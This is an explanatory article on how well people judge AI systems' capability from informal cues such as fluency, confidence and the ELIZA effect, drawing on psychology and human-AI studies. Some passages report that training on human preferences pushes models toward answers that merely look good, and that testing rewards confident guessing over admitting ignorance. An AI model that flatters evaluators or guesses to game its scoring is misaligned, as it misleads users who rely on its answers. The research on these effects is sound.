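# How reliable are people's informal impressions of an AI system's intelligence?

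## What is an informal impression, and what would make it reliable?

An informal impression of an AI system is a judgement of what the system can do that does not come from a test with tasks and scoring fixed in advance. People form such impressions when they chat with an assistant, watch a demonstration, use a coding tool at work for a month, or listen to a colleague describe what it did. Two people who run the same test on the same system should get nearly the same score, but if they each chat with it for an hour they may agree on very little, because they will ask about different things and notice different things in the answers.

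Both are attempts to judge capability, which here means how often a system succeeds at a stated kind of task under stated conditions. For example, a system may solve many more programming problems when it can run its code and try again than when it has to answer at once. "Intelligence" is a vaguer word. When people call a system smart, they usually combine many capabilities into one rating. That works reasonably well for people, because a person who is good at one mental task tends to be good at others. It is riskier for AI systems, which often succeed at tasks people find hard and fail at tasks people find easy.

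Present systems are very capable, so an impression of great ability is often correct. It is unclear how accurately people can judge a system's level of ability, or which tasks it does well, from impressions alone. Tests also cover only some tasks, and a badly chosen set can mislead as much as an unrepresentative hour of chat. But anyone can inspect a test's tasks and scoring, so its errors are easier to find.

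People also confuse three judgements about a system: how capable it is, whether it is conscious (has experiences of its own), and whether to act on its advice. A person can make one of these judgements without the others. Hardly anyone thinks a pocket calculator feels anything, yet everyone trusts its long division. Dog owners are sure that their dogs feel pain but don't rely on them for advice. Reliance depends on stakes and alternatives as much as on capability. A traveller with no phrasebook will act on a translation she thinks is shaky, while a doctor may refuse to follow a system she considers excellent because she would have to answer for any mistake it made. So when people confide in a chatbot or do as it suggests, that is only weak evidence of how capable they think it is.

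### Three ways to be right

An impression can be well calibrated, meaning that the system succeeds overall as often as the person expects. It can also let the person tell a system's right answers from its wrong ones, or a stronger system from a weaker one, which is called discrimination. And it can let the person correctly predict success on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets six right. Ruth reads the answers and says she is 90% sure that each one is correct. The true rate is 60%, so she is 30 points too high. She gave every answer the same figure, so her figures don't help identify the four wrong ones. Karl says 70% for each of the six right answers and 50% for each of the four wrong ones. His average is (6 × 70 + 4 × 50) ÷ 10 = 62%, two points too high, and he discriminates perfectly because he rated every right answer above every wrong one.

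Karl would still fail a stricter check of calibration, made separately at each level of stated confidence. The answers he called 70% likely to be right were all right, and the ones he called 50% likely were all wrong, so his estimates should have been more extreme. Ines, who says 60% for every answer, passes even the stricter check, but she is no more use than Ruth to someone looking for errors. A person can have good calibration without good discrimination, or the reverse, and which one matters depends on the job. A manager deciding whether to buy the system needs to know how often it is right overall, while an editor who has to approve its answers one at a time needs to tell the right ones from the wrong ones. Similarly, someone who rates every system 20 points too high can still rank them in the right order.

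Predicting how a system will do on unseen tasks is harder. Suppose the ten questions were about European history and the next ten are about tax law. Whether Karl's skill carries over depends on where it came from. If he already knew the history, he was checking the answers against his own knowledge and learned little about the system. If he noticed that the system went wrong whenever a question required an exact date, he has a rule he can at least test on tax deadlines. Most decisions about AI systems concern tasks that the person deciding hasn't seen the system do, so this is the kind of accuracy people most need from an impression.

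### Cues and what they are worth

People infer an AI system's capability from cues, observable features such as polish, speed or tone, because they can't see its success rate in a conversation. The psychologist Egon Brunswik's lens model describes this kind of inference. Kaufmann, Adelman and colleagues (2025), in *Brunswik's Lens Model*, trace the original idea to Brunswik's colleague Fritz Heider, though Brunswik was the one who cared about experiments and numbers.

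In the lens model, a person can't directly observe what they want to know, here a system's capability, so they judge it from cues. Each cue has a validity, which is how strongly it goes together with capability, and a weight, which is how much the person relies on it. A judgement is accurate only if the person weights each cue according to its validity. Someone who is impressed by quick, courteous answers, when speed and courtesy have little to do with correctness, will misjudge a system however attentively they read.

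Cue validity also depends on the environment. A pupil who writes clearly about photosynthesis has probably understood it, because pupils find it hard to write clearly about something they don't understand. People learned how much weight to give such cues by judging other people. Fluency, meaning how smoothly a text reads whether or not it is correct, does not necessarily indicate the same thing when a machine wrote the text.

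One of the first applications of the model outside perception concerned intelligence. Kaufmann and colleagues recount that in 1955 Kenneth Hammond had ten clinical psychologists estimate the IQ of 78 patients from four features of their responses to the Rorschach inkblot test. He then compared the estimates with the patients' scores on a standard IQ test. The median correlation was 0.47, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. That is well above guessing, but it leaves nearly four fifths of the variation in tested IQ unaccounted for, even though the judges were trained and were judging other human beings. The correlation measures discrimination, or how well the clinicians told patients apart. It doesn't measure calibration, or whether their estimates were at the right level, because adding 20 points to every estimate a clinician made would leave the correlation unchanged.

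The model comes with an equation that helps to locate what has gone wrong. In the form that *Determinants of linear judgment* gives, and leaving aside one term, it reads:

accuracy = G × Rₑ × Rₛ

Here G is how well the judge's weights match the true ones, Rₑ is how well the cues can predict the truth, and Rₛ is how consistently the judge applies his own weights. People often judge identical cues differently on different occasions. The omitted term covers what a weighted sum of the cues misses in both the truth and the judge's judgments, and it is zero when those two remainders are unrelated.

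A judge with good cues (Rₑ = 0.8), fair consistency (Rₛ = 0.9) and poor weights (G = 0.5) has an accuracy of 0.36. A second judge with the same consistency and perfect weights, but poor cues (Rₑ = 0.4), has the same accuracy. Feedback about which cues to trust could double the first judge's accuracy. It wouldn't help the second, who needs better evidence, such as whether the system's code runs rather than how it reads. When people misjudge AI, the problem may quite often be that a short conversation doesn't contain much information about the capability in question, though complaints that people are naive about AI assume that they weigh the cues badly.

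### ELIZA and LaMDA

The standard example of a misleading impression is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the mid-1960s. The program looked for keywords in a typed sentence, split the sentence by a rule attached to the keyword, and inserted a piece of it into a stock reply (Weizenbaum, 1966). "I am" followed by anything could become "How long have you been" followed by the same words. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist of the school of Carl Rogers, who mostly repeats patients' remarks back to them. Weizenbaum chose this setting because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a therapist answers a remark about a boat ride with "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist has a reason for asking.

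In 1966, Weizenbaum reported very little about what ELIZA's users believed. He wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he didn't say how many subjects there were or describe the procedure. He then asked what experimental design would make such a trial rigorous. The more famous story is about his secretary, who had watched him build the program for months. She began typing to it and, after a few exchanges, asked him to leave the room. He published the story in 1967 and again in a 1976 book, where he wrote of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers called this the ELIZA effect, the tendency to read more understanding or intelligence into a responsive program than it has.

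Berry and Ciston (2024) found that the well-known conversation between ELIZA and a "young lady" exists in several differing versions. They speculated that the women in Weizenbaum's accounts might be composites, though they accepted that the secretary did use the program. Shrager (2021) writes in *Joseph Weizenbaum's Original ELIZA* that Weizenbaum almost certainly constructed the published conversation, or at least cleaned it up heavily. The only known transcripts of real people using the original program come from a psychiatric research project published in 1967.

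Other anecdotes are mixed. Weizenbaum told an interviewer that many psychiatrists around Cambridge had been "instant converts". But Shrager reproduces a programmer's recollection of two psychology professors who laughed and said the program was perfect for showing students how not to do this kind of therapy. In *A Turing Test Passed*, Bobrow told of somebody at his company who mistook a version of the program for Bobrow himself. That person thought he was typing to a colleague, so he hadn't formed an opinion of a program.

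The secretary's request is also weak evidence of how intelligent she thought the machine was. She knew she was typing to a machine, and she could want privacy for personal remarks without believing it was intelligent. *Beyond humanism*, an article on relations between people and chatbots, objects on similar grounds to describing users as deluded, arguing that most know what they are talking to and form an attachment anyway.

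ELIZA gives good reason to doubt one cue, the feeling that a conversation makes sense. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with the program in the late 1960s, had already shown how much of that sense the human can supply. *Machine Down* (Eisenmann, Mlynář and colleagues, 2023) describes experiments in which he invited people to ask a "counsellor" yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but participants found them meaningful and often said they had seen at a glance what the counsellor meant. Weizenbaum had reached a similar view: the knowledge and reasoning that users credited to ELIZA were, in his phrase, "the speaker's contribution to the conversation". If the judge supplies much of the sense, a conversation that makes sense is weak evidence about the system. Weizenbaum proposed a better sign, whether the listener can draw valid conclusions from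 what it hears. ELIZA could not do this, because it discarded nearly everything users typed.

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient, and he published a transcript of an interview with it as evidence. Eisenmann and colleagues note that commentators attributed his claim to the ELIZA effect. Lemoine had asked LaMDA what made it a person if ELIZA was not one, and it replied that it used language with understanding and intelligence. A programmer could have put that sentence into ELIZA's script, so it has almost no validity as a cue, and in this respect the comparison with ELIZA fits.

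The comparison is misleading in another respect. Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was conscious, and one can reject that claim without settling what LaMDA could do. In the same exchange, LaMDA was asked whether ELIZA had been a person, and it correctly described how ELIZA worked. ELIZA could not have produced such a description unless someone had written it in beforehand. The transcript was therefore poor evidence of consciousness but fair evidence of a real conversational capability, and a reader who dismissed all of it as illusion would have underestimated what LaMDA could do.

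### How impressions reach formal assessments

Developers and governments use tests to decide what an AI system can do and whether it is safe to release, but tests leave gaps that people fill with judgement. Some of this judgement comes from specialists, such as a virologist who estimates how much a system would help a novice in the laboratory. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such opinions into numerical estimates. These estimates can look like measurements even if they are based on an afternoon of use and some talk with colleagues.

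Some informal impressions come from red-teamers, people whom a developer or public body brings in to probe a system for dangerous abilities or failures. They choose many of their own prompts and decide when they have seen enough, so their reports mix observations that others can repeat, such as a working exploit, with overall judgments that rest on impression.

Executives at AI companies have seen systems and internal test results that the public has not, and they hear what their engineers think. When an executive tells investors or a legislature that a model works like a capable colleague, the listeners usually cannot tell how much of the claim is based on tests and how much on a short, favorable experience with the product.

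## Why does fluent language read as intelligence?

People can roughly judge a stranger's intelligence from a short recording, and nearly everything they get right comes from hearing the stranger talk. For *Convergence of stranger ratings of personality and intelligence with self-ratings, partner ratings* (1993), the psychologists Borkenau and Liebler filmed people, gave them an intelligence test, and asked strangers to rate their intelligence from the films. When the strangers could hear the film, their ratings correlated 0.38 with the test scores, not far below the 0.47 that Hammond's clinicians reached with inkblots. When the film was silent, the ratings had no reliable relation to the scores.

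If ratings and test scores both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.38 means that when a stranger rates two people, the one rated higher will also have the higher test score about 62% of the time. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

In *Observable attributes as manifestations and cues of personality and intelligence*, published in 1995, the same psychologists examined which features the strangers had relied on. They filmed fifty pairs of close acquaintances and measured features such as hair colour, stature and mannerisms. Strangers inferred intelligence from both how people looked and how they sounded, but only the sound accounted for the link between their judgments and measured intelligence. Listeners' ratings of how fluently someone speaks have correlated with tested intelligence as highly as 0.53, so a judge who attended only to fluency might well be more accurate than the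 usual overall impression.

Hedrih (2026), in *Intelligent people are better judges of the intelligence of others*, describes an experiment in which Christoph Heine and colleagues had 198 people judge intelligence from fifty one-minute videos of people reading a weather report aloud, explaining the word "symmetry" or acting out a short scene. The more accurate judges tended to be more intelligent themselves, and they relied on how clearly a person articulated and on the person's vocabulary and content. Most of the judges were students, many of them in psychology, so they may have known what to listen for. A chatbot has a wide vocabulary whether or not its answer is correct, and one with a synthetic voice also articulates clearly. People who have learned to judge others well by these cues may therefore be easily impressed by a machine, though Heine's experiment included no machines.

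Speech is a worse cue to intelligence when the speaker shapes it to impress. People who try to seem intelligent succeed with strangers watching a video, but not with the person they are talking to. Developers train chatbots partly on which answers people prefer, which pushes the systems towards answers that look good to readers.

### Job interviews

The unstructured interview, where the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind, is the closest thing in working life to an hour of chat with an AI system. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) present revised estimates of how well different hiring methods predict job performance. The correlation for unstructured interviews is 0.19, half the 0.38 reported in a widely cited 1998 summary. At 0.19, an interviewer choosing between two candidates picks the better performer about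 56% of the time. The correlation also varies between settings, and in roughly one in ten it is zero or below.

The older figure was higher because of a statistical correction. Employers can observe job performance only in the people they hired, who are more alike than the applicants were, and this narrower range lowers the correlation. Earlier researchers corrected for this, but they took the size of the correction from studies that began with applicants and applied it to studies of existing staff, where the narrowing is usually slight. Some critics, mainly discussing ability tests, reply that omitting the correction is also a judgement call and makes the new estimates too low.

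Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and the interviewer scores the answers on a set scale, predict job performance at 0.42. A smooth talker presumably still has an advantage in them, but they do more than twice as well as unstructured interviews. Neither figure purely measures how well people judge mental ability, because job performance also depends on effort and luck. Even a test of mental ability predicts it at only 0.31.

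Sackett and colleagues connect their results to an old distinction between signs and samples. A sign is evidence of a general trait from which an employer infers that the candidate can do the job, while a sample is a piece of the job itself. Most of the methods at the top of their list are tailored to the specific job, and several use samples of it. An AI system's eloquence is a sign, whereas a program it wrote that passes the user's tests is a sample.

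### From good language to good thought

Speech is a useful cue to a person's intelligence because human abilities tend to be correlated. Le Blob's *Defining and measuring intelligence*, an explainer from a French science site, describes the most widely accepted model of intelligence as a system of connected abilities, including language, spatial reasoning, arithmetic, memory and abstract thinking. So when a woman explains symmetry clearly, her listener also learns a little about how well she would do at arithmetic.

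Written out, the step from good language to good thought goes like this:

1. This text is grammatical, well organised and to the point.
2. Only an author with a good command of the language could have produced it.
3. An author with a good command of the language can also think well about the subject.
4. So the author of this text can think well about the subject.

Cognitive scientists call the skill in the second premise formal linguistic competence, the knowledge of a language's words, grammar and habits of style. They contrast it with functional linguistic competence, the ability to use language to do things in the world, such as reasoning through a problem, keeping track of who did what, or getting the facts right. In these terms, the third premise is that anyone with formal competence also has functional competence.

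The argument fails at the second premise for ELIZA, because its sentences came from Weizenbaum's script or from the user. A modern language model does command the language and composes sentences that nobody has written before, so the weak premise in its case is the third.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word across an enormous quantity of text. Every sentence in that text teaches the model grammar and tone, while the filing deadline for an obscure tax form may appear only a few times. The model can therefore write a well-formed sentence about the deadline long before anyone should rely on it for the date. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Plausibility as Failure* that this kind of training rewards coherence and plausibility over factual truth. Developers later also reward correct answers in subjects like mathematics and programming. This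 builds functional competence, but more in some subjects than in others, while the prose reads much the same in all of them.

Even among people, fluent language and other mental abilities only tend to go together. Some stroke patients lose most of their language and can still do arithmetic, and plenty of people talk well about work they can't do. But the tendency is strong enough to be worth relying on when we judge people, which is why the habit is hard to drop when the author is a machine.

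A bad argument can still have a true conclusion, and with present systems it often does. Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, an overview of the university's research on the subject, says that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the greatest puzzles in mathematics. Such a solution would be just as impressive in clumsy English. So the failure of the third premise gives no reason to think that a fluent system is stupid. It only means that a reader has to judge the system's reasoning by something other than its fluency.

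### Ease of reading

Good prose can also sway readers who never think about the author. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily people take something in. A statement can be easy to take in because the type is clear, the words are common, or the reader has come across it before, and people tend to treat that ease as a sign that the statement is true. In a typical experiment, researchers print trivia, such as the claim that a certain town is in Chile, in colours that either stand out from the background or nearly match it. Readers judge the easier-to-read claims true slightly more often.

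How easy a statement is to take in is a weak cue to its truth, because people probably hear true statements repeated more often than false ones, and repetition makes a statement easier to take in. The colour of the type can also make a sentence easier to read, but it has no bearing on whether the sentence is true. Readers can confuse the two because they notice only that the sentence was easy to read.

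Ease of reading also affects what readers think of the author. They tend to rate a writer as less intelligent when he swaps plain words for needlessly long ones. These effects are modest, and some related findings have not replicated. For example, an early study reported that hard-to-read type makes people reason more carefully, but other researchers did not find this effect when they repeated the experiment with many more participants.

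Chatbots write prose that is very easy to read, with common words, evenly paced sentences and headings wherever they might help. If readers only drew inferences about the author from the text, telling them that the author is a machine should make them more careful. It wouldn't remove the feeling of ease, which doesn't depend on who they think wrote the text. In practice the inference and the feeling probably work together, and few experiments separate them.

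However, readers don't always assume that a more readable text is better informed. In one experiment, they found text from a language model clearer and more engaging than text by people, but rated the two about equally for competence and trustworthiness.

### Fluent and wrong

In 2026, communication scientists at Radboud University tested four versions of a chatbot, which wrote either fluently or curtly and gave answers either with or without errors. The participants had first passed a knowledge quiz. According to the university, they rated the fluent chatbot that gave wrong information just as highly as the curt one that gave correct answers.

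The two chatbots in this comparison differ in both fluency and accuracy, so they could tie even if readers noticed the errors. Suppose that fluency adds one point on a seven-point scale of credibility and errors take one away. If the curt, correct chatbot gets 5, the fluent, wrong one also gets 5. If readers had missed every error, the fluent, wrong chatbot would have scored 6 and come out ahead. So if fluency helped at all, as the university's headline implies, the errors must have lowered the chatbot's rating by as much as fluency raised it. That fits with the quiz, since readers who know a subject can notice mistakes in it.

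The same result means that people underrated the curt chatbot, which gave correct answers but rated no higher than one that gave wrong information. People who judge by fluency will underrate terse systems as well as overrate fluent ones, and underrating is easy to overlook because nobody complains about it.

Readers also respond to how closely an answer fits their question. In experiments by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar, people trusted a chatbot more when it was more conversational, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong" (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). Sundar's explanation is that the reply seems tailored to the user's particular question. Before chatbots, a reply that fitted a question this closely usually came from someone who had understood it. Search engines return pages that people wrote for other purposes,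 and perhaps the poor fit made people more careful.

Style seems to have swayed readers even in programming, where they could check the substance. Workplace Insight's *ChatGPT produces half-baked answers most of the time* (2024) describes a Purdue University study of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. The researchers found misinformation in 52% of the answers, yet people were inclined to trust them because they were polite and well-spoken. The error rate comes from an old version of ChatGPT, and current systems program far better. The readers' response to polite, fluent answers is less likely to be out of date, because people have changed much less than the models since then.

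Readers can still tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 people answers that were genuine, slightly hallucinated or badly hallucinated (containing inaccurate or made-up content). On average, readers rated the genuine answers as truer. A model can write an invented answer as smoothly as a genuine one, so readers were presumably relying on what they already knew or found plausible. If so, they should be worst at telling the answers apart on subjects they know nothing about, which are often the subjects they ask a chatbot about.

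People also check answers less as checking gets harder. Oliveira and colleagues had evaluators judge answers from several anonymous language models over three rounds. The criteria included logical reasoning, quality of language, and whether the sources cited existed and were relevant. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted well-formed wrong answers as credible. They also tended to merge correctness, relevance and consistency into one general impression, which limits how much it helps to score each criterion separately.

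Density may not be the whole explanation, though. The researchers changed both the tasks and the scoring method between rounds, moving from rating scales to checklists, and evaluators may have grown tired by the third round. Any of these could push people towards judging by appearances. The exact cause may not matter much to someone using a chatbot at work, because long answers and tired readers often occur together.

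### Do better models write better?

One defense of fluency as a cue to intelligence is that better models have also written better throughout the history of the technology. The language models of 2019 tended to become incoherent after a few paragraphs, and they couldn't do much else either. Ranking models from then until now by their prose would put them in roughly the right order.

Even if more fluent models tend to be more accurate, fluency may not help readers tell which of a single model's answers are correct. Suppose three models each answer 100 questions. Readers rate model A's prose 5 out of 10, B's 7 and C's 9. A gets 40 questions right, B gets 60 and C gets 80. Suppose also that each model writes its wrong answers exactly as well as its right ones.

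Across all 300 answers, the right ones have an average fluency of 7.4 and the wrong ones 6.3. Fluency is therefore a real cue to correctness, and a person who has used all three models will have learned that better prose means better answers. But if that person then uses only model C, the best of the three, fluency can't help them find the wrong answers, because all 100 of its answers rate 9 for fluency, including the 20 that are wrong.

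Real models are less tidy than this. A model may write a little worse on subjects it handles poorly, and then its prose would give readers some evidence of whether it is correct. But when the Radboud scientists put errors into fluent prose, or when a model invents a source in the right format, the style gives no sign of the error, and readers need something else to catch it.

As language models improve, their remaining errors can become harder to spot. A September 2024 study in *Nature*, covered in OODA Loop's *Bigger AI chatbots more inclined to spew nonsense*, compared smaller and larger versions of several families of language models. The larger, more refined versions were more accurate, but they were also less likely to avoid a question by saying they didn't know or changing the subject, so a larger share of their failures were wrong answers.

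Suppose an old model answers 50 questions out of 100 correctly, declines 30 and gets 20 wrong, while its successor answers 70 correctly, declines 5 and gets 25 wrong. The successor is more capable, but the share of its answers that are correct is only slightly higher, at 74% compared with 71%, and the user has five more wrong answers to catch. When the old model declined, the user at least knew to look elsewhere. The models in the *Nature* study are old now, and how often a system declines depends on how its developer trains it, so the same pattern may not hold for every later system.

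Fluency is probably less useful than it used to be even for choosing between models, because the leading systems of 2026 all write smooth, correct prose in the major languages. The same narrowing of range complicates the interview studies. The remaining differences in style among these systems mostly reflect their developers' choices about tone and length. Users who vote on competing answers also favor length and formatting, which affects public rankings.

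Bad prose can still give users good reason to doubt an answer, as when the system contradicts itself within a paragraph or loses track of the question. When the task is itself writing, such as polishing a letter or putting a contract into plain English, good prose demonstrates part of the ability required. A reader can see that the plain-English contract is clear, but she has to check the original to know whether the meaning has changed.

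## How much does apparent confidence sway people?

Listeners have good reasons to believe a person who sounds sure. People usually have some idea of what they know, so they tend to hesitate over the answers they get wrong. They also risk losing trust if they sound certain and are wrong. A mechanic who swears that the brakes are fine when they aren't loses the customer, so a sensible mechanic who doesn't know says that he'd have to look. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) cites earlier research in which groups decided better than individuals only when their members shared how confident they were.

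A language model faces no penalty for a wrong answer while it is writing. Its developer may lose customers over wrong answers, but that changes how the model writes only if the developer trains and tests it accordingly. Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right gains 0.1 points on average by guessing. If the test deducted a point for a wrong answer, the same guess would lose 0.8 points on average. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites research suggesting that common ways of testing models encourage them to guess.

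A model trained in this way may sound equally sure of everything, in which case its tone can't help people pick out the wrong answers. While preparing an experiment for *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) noticed that their language model's default answers lacked words such as "might" and "possibly".

### What the model computes and what readers believe

Language models produce some information about when they are likely to be wrong. When a model chooses among four options, it computes a probability for each, and the probability of the chosen option can serve as a measure of the model's confidence. Chatbot users normally see only the written answer. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches users.

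GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. Each participant read 40 questions with a model's answers and explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. The models are old, so their scores don't reflect how well current models perform.

The researchers scored people's estimates and the model's own probabilities in the same two ways. For calibration error, they applied the stricter check that Karl failed in the ten-question example and averaged the differences across confidence levels. For discrimination, they calculated the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for someone who guesses. The last column of the table covers a remedy they tried afterwards.

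| | Model's own probabilities | People, default explanations | People, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error in points, GPT-3.5 | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| Calibration error in points, PaLM 2 | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| Calibration error in points, small GPT-4o | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 75% | 59% | 69% |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 75% | 60% | 65% |
| Discrimination, small GPT-4o | 78% | 59% | 69% |

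With default explanations, people were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, and this was true for every model. The models' own probabilities were a much better guide to which answers were right, a difference Steyvers and colleagues call the discrimination gap. The calibration gap varied more. It was large for the two models that answered exam questions, where people mostly overestimated the model, but only about two points for the trivia questions.

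Some of the overestimate comes from how the researchers chose the questions. They sampled across the whole range of the model's confidence, which brought in many hard questions. GPT-3.5 got 55% of the selected questions right, compared with 63% of the full set. A reader who knew GPT-3.5's usual record would have overestimated its accuracy on the selected questions by eight points. The selection can't explain the discrimination gap, because people's judgments and the model's probabilities covered the same questions.

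In further experiments, Steyvers and colleagues varied how long the explanation was and how sure it sounded. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34. The barest replies gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure", about nine words. People became more confident in an answer as the explanation grew longer, but they didn't get better at spotting the wrong ones. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 54% with long explanations and 57% with the barest replies, a difference too small to mean much. Both figures are low, probably because the certainty stated in these replies was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

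When a person writes at length, it is a fair sign of knowledge, as clear writing is, and each extra sentence gives the reader another chance to catch a mistake. But a model can produce extra sentences very easily.

### Wording that follows the odds

If the model's probabilities are informative and its prose isn't, an obvious remedy is to match the prose to the probabilities. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this using data from people who had read explanations that said "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", regardless of the model's probability. They kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match the probability, such as "I am sure" on answers to which GPT-3.5 gave a probability above 75%.

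People judged whether answers were correct much more accurately when the wording matched the model's confidence. The matched wording closed the gap between people and the model in telling right answers from wrong ones by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, half for the small GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2. On the trivia questions, people's calibration error fell below that of the model's own probabilities.

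These figures somewhat overstate how well the remedy works, because the researchers picked the cut-off points that worked best on the same data. Discrimination for GPT-3.5 averaged 65% across all the cut-offs they tried, still better than the 59% for default explanations. Nobody in the study used a system whose wording matched its probabilities throughout, and people who did might learn to rely on the phrases more.

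The matched wording improved people's estimates, but it did not make their own answers to the exam questions more accurate, even though they gave them after seeing the model's. Across the exam experiments, when participants overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. People could tell when to doubt the model but didn't know enough to replace its answer, so a warning is more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

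### Confidence that the observer adds

People also see confidence in machines when nothing in the machines' behaviour expresses it. In the first of seven preregistered experiments by Colombatto and Fleming, participants watched an agent decide which of two grainy images contained a faint striped pattern, and rated from 0 to 100 how confident it seemed. They believed the agent was another person in some rounds and a robot in others, but the same procedure generated the accuracy and speed of both.

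The robot averaged 54 and the person 46. In two more experiments with the same task, a robot averaged 64 against the person's 52, and a "computer algorithm" averaged 57 against the person's 48. In a fourth, where the agents had to say which of two countries had more or fewer people, the difference shrank to 63 against 59. In all four experiments, participants also rated the machine as more competent than the person, by between 0.63 and 0.83 standard deviations, although the machine had performed no better.

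The fifth experiment measured whether people took advice. Participants who disagreed with the agent could change their answer, and the odds that they did were about four times as high when the advice came from an algorithm.

In the sixth, the agents named the emotion on a face, and the overall difference between machine and person disappeared. Participants gave higher ratings to whichever agent they watched second.

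Colombatto and Fleming suspected that machines seem confident because people already believe they are accurate, at least at tasks like spotting patterns. To test this, they had participants in the last experiment watch two algorithms, one of which was right 79% of the time and the other 54%. Both algorithms were then right 65% of the time, but participants still rated the one with the better record as more confident, by 59 to 55. So a belief about accuracy can by itself raise perceived confidence. This difference is smaller than the gap of 9 to 12 points between machine and person in the pattern task. Other assumptions about machines may contribute to that larger gap, or a few minutes of watching an algorithm may create a weaker belief than years of experience with computers.

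This makes confidence hard to use as evidence of capability, because here what people already believed about capability changed how they interpreted confidence. Someone who argues that a system must be good because it seems sure may be counting the same belief twice.

None of these agents was a chatbot, and most made perceptual choices without words. A chatbot's wording gives people much more information to judge by, which could strengthen the effect or outweigh it. The difference between machine and person also narrowed as participants saw more of each agent's choices, so it probably matters most for first impressions.

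### Wrong advice and "I don't know"

A ready answer from an AI system can also remove people's doubts about their own knowledge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments that asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform. Participants could always decline to answer. Some had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers chose questions that the model almost always answered wrongly.

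In the first experiment, people without the AI declined to answer 36% of the questions and people with it declined 6%. When a later experiment displayed the advice automatically, the figures were 35% and 1%. With no money at stake, people without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and people with it got 9.2%, so some of them must have replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. In one experiment, people also rated their confidence in their answers from 0 to 100, averaging 30 without the AI and 76 with it.

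Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for a right answer and charged them ten cents for a wrong one, so answering was worthwhile only if the chance of being right was above 50%. These participants followed the AI less and got more answers right than those with no money at stake, but they still rarely declined to answer. In one of these experiments, people with the AI declined 8% of the questions, got 16% right and 76% wrong, and lost an average of six cents a question. People without it declined 41%, got 27% right, and lost about half a cent a question.

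This evidence shows more about how much people rely on an AI than about how capable they think it is. When nothing is at stake, a wrong answer is no worse than a blank, so a person may copy an answer that she thinks has only a 20% chance of being right. Marcoccia and colleagues asked participants how confident they were in their own answers, but not how accurate they thought the AI was. Still, someone who copies an answer and is then 76% sure of it presumably has a high opinion of the source.

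That opinion may even be reasonable. A participant who expected a chatbot to be right about three quarters of the time might have been close to the truth on everyday questions. But the researchers picked six questions that the model would get wrong, and participants had no sign that these were different. The experiments therefore show that people can badly fail to notice where a system is weak, but not that they overrate AI systems in general.

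### When confidence puts people off

A confident AI system doesn't always persuade people. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), Loconte, Monaro and colleagues asked 373 people to judge whether written accounts of car accidents, operations and missed deadlines were true. Each account came with a rating from a fictitious AI lie detector, on a scale from −50 (certain lie) to 50 (certain truth), and participants answered on the same scale. The more confidently the detector rated an account as a lie, the further participants' ratings were from the detector's.

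Part of this pattern may come from the scale. A participant who ignores the detector and always answers 5 will be 10 points away from a hesitant accusation at −5 and 50 points away from a confident one at −45, even though she treated both the same way. Accuracy is better evidence. When the detector was right 89% of the time, its ratings discriminated between true and false accounts at 90%, compared with 76% for the people it advised. They overruled it often enough to make their judgments less accurate than if they had followed it.

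Loconte and colleagues suggest that participants were wary of making false accusations and overestimated their own ability to spot lies. On average, participants did rate themselves slightly above the detector. People may think of catching a liar, like naming the emotion on a face, as a job for humans. If so, the result fits Colombatto and Fleming's last experiment, since people should be less swayed by a machine's confidence at tasks where they doubt its accuracy.

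Emphatic replies can also be less persuasive than plain ones. Wu and colleagues asked 304 people how strongly they believed various factual claims and opinions, before and after they read an AI's reply. Replies with a hedge such as "I'm not sure" moved people 10.6 points towards the AI's position on a 100-point scale, emphatic replies with words like "undoubtedly" moved them 13.2 points, and neutral replies moved them 15.6. Removing emphatic words from an AI's replies would therefore not make people much more careful.

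The AI's replies to the factual claims in this experiment were always right, so hedging them only made people slower to correct their mistakes. Hedging therefore works as a remedy only if the AI hedges mainly when it is wrong. A system that hedges everything will lower people's estimates overall, which may improve calibration if they were too high but won't help anyone find the errors.

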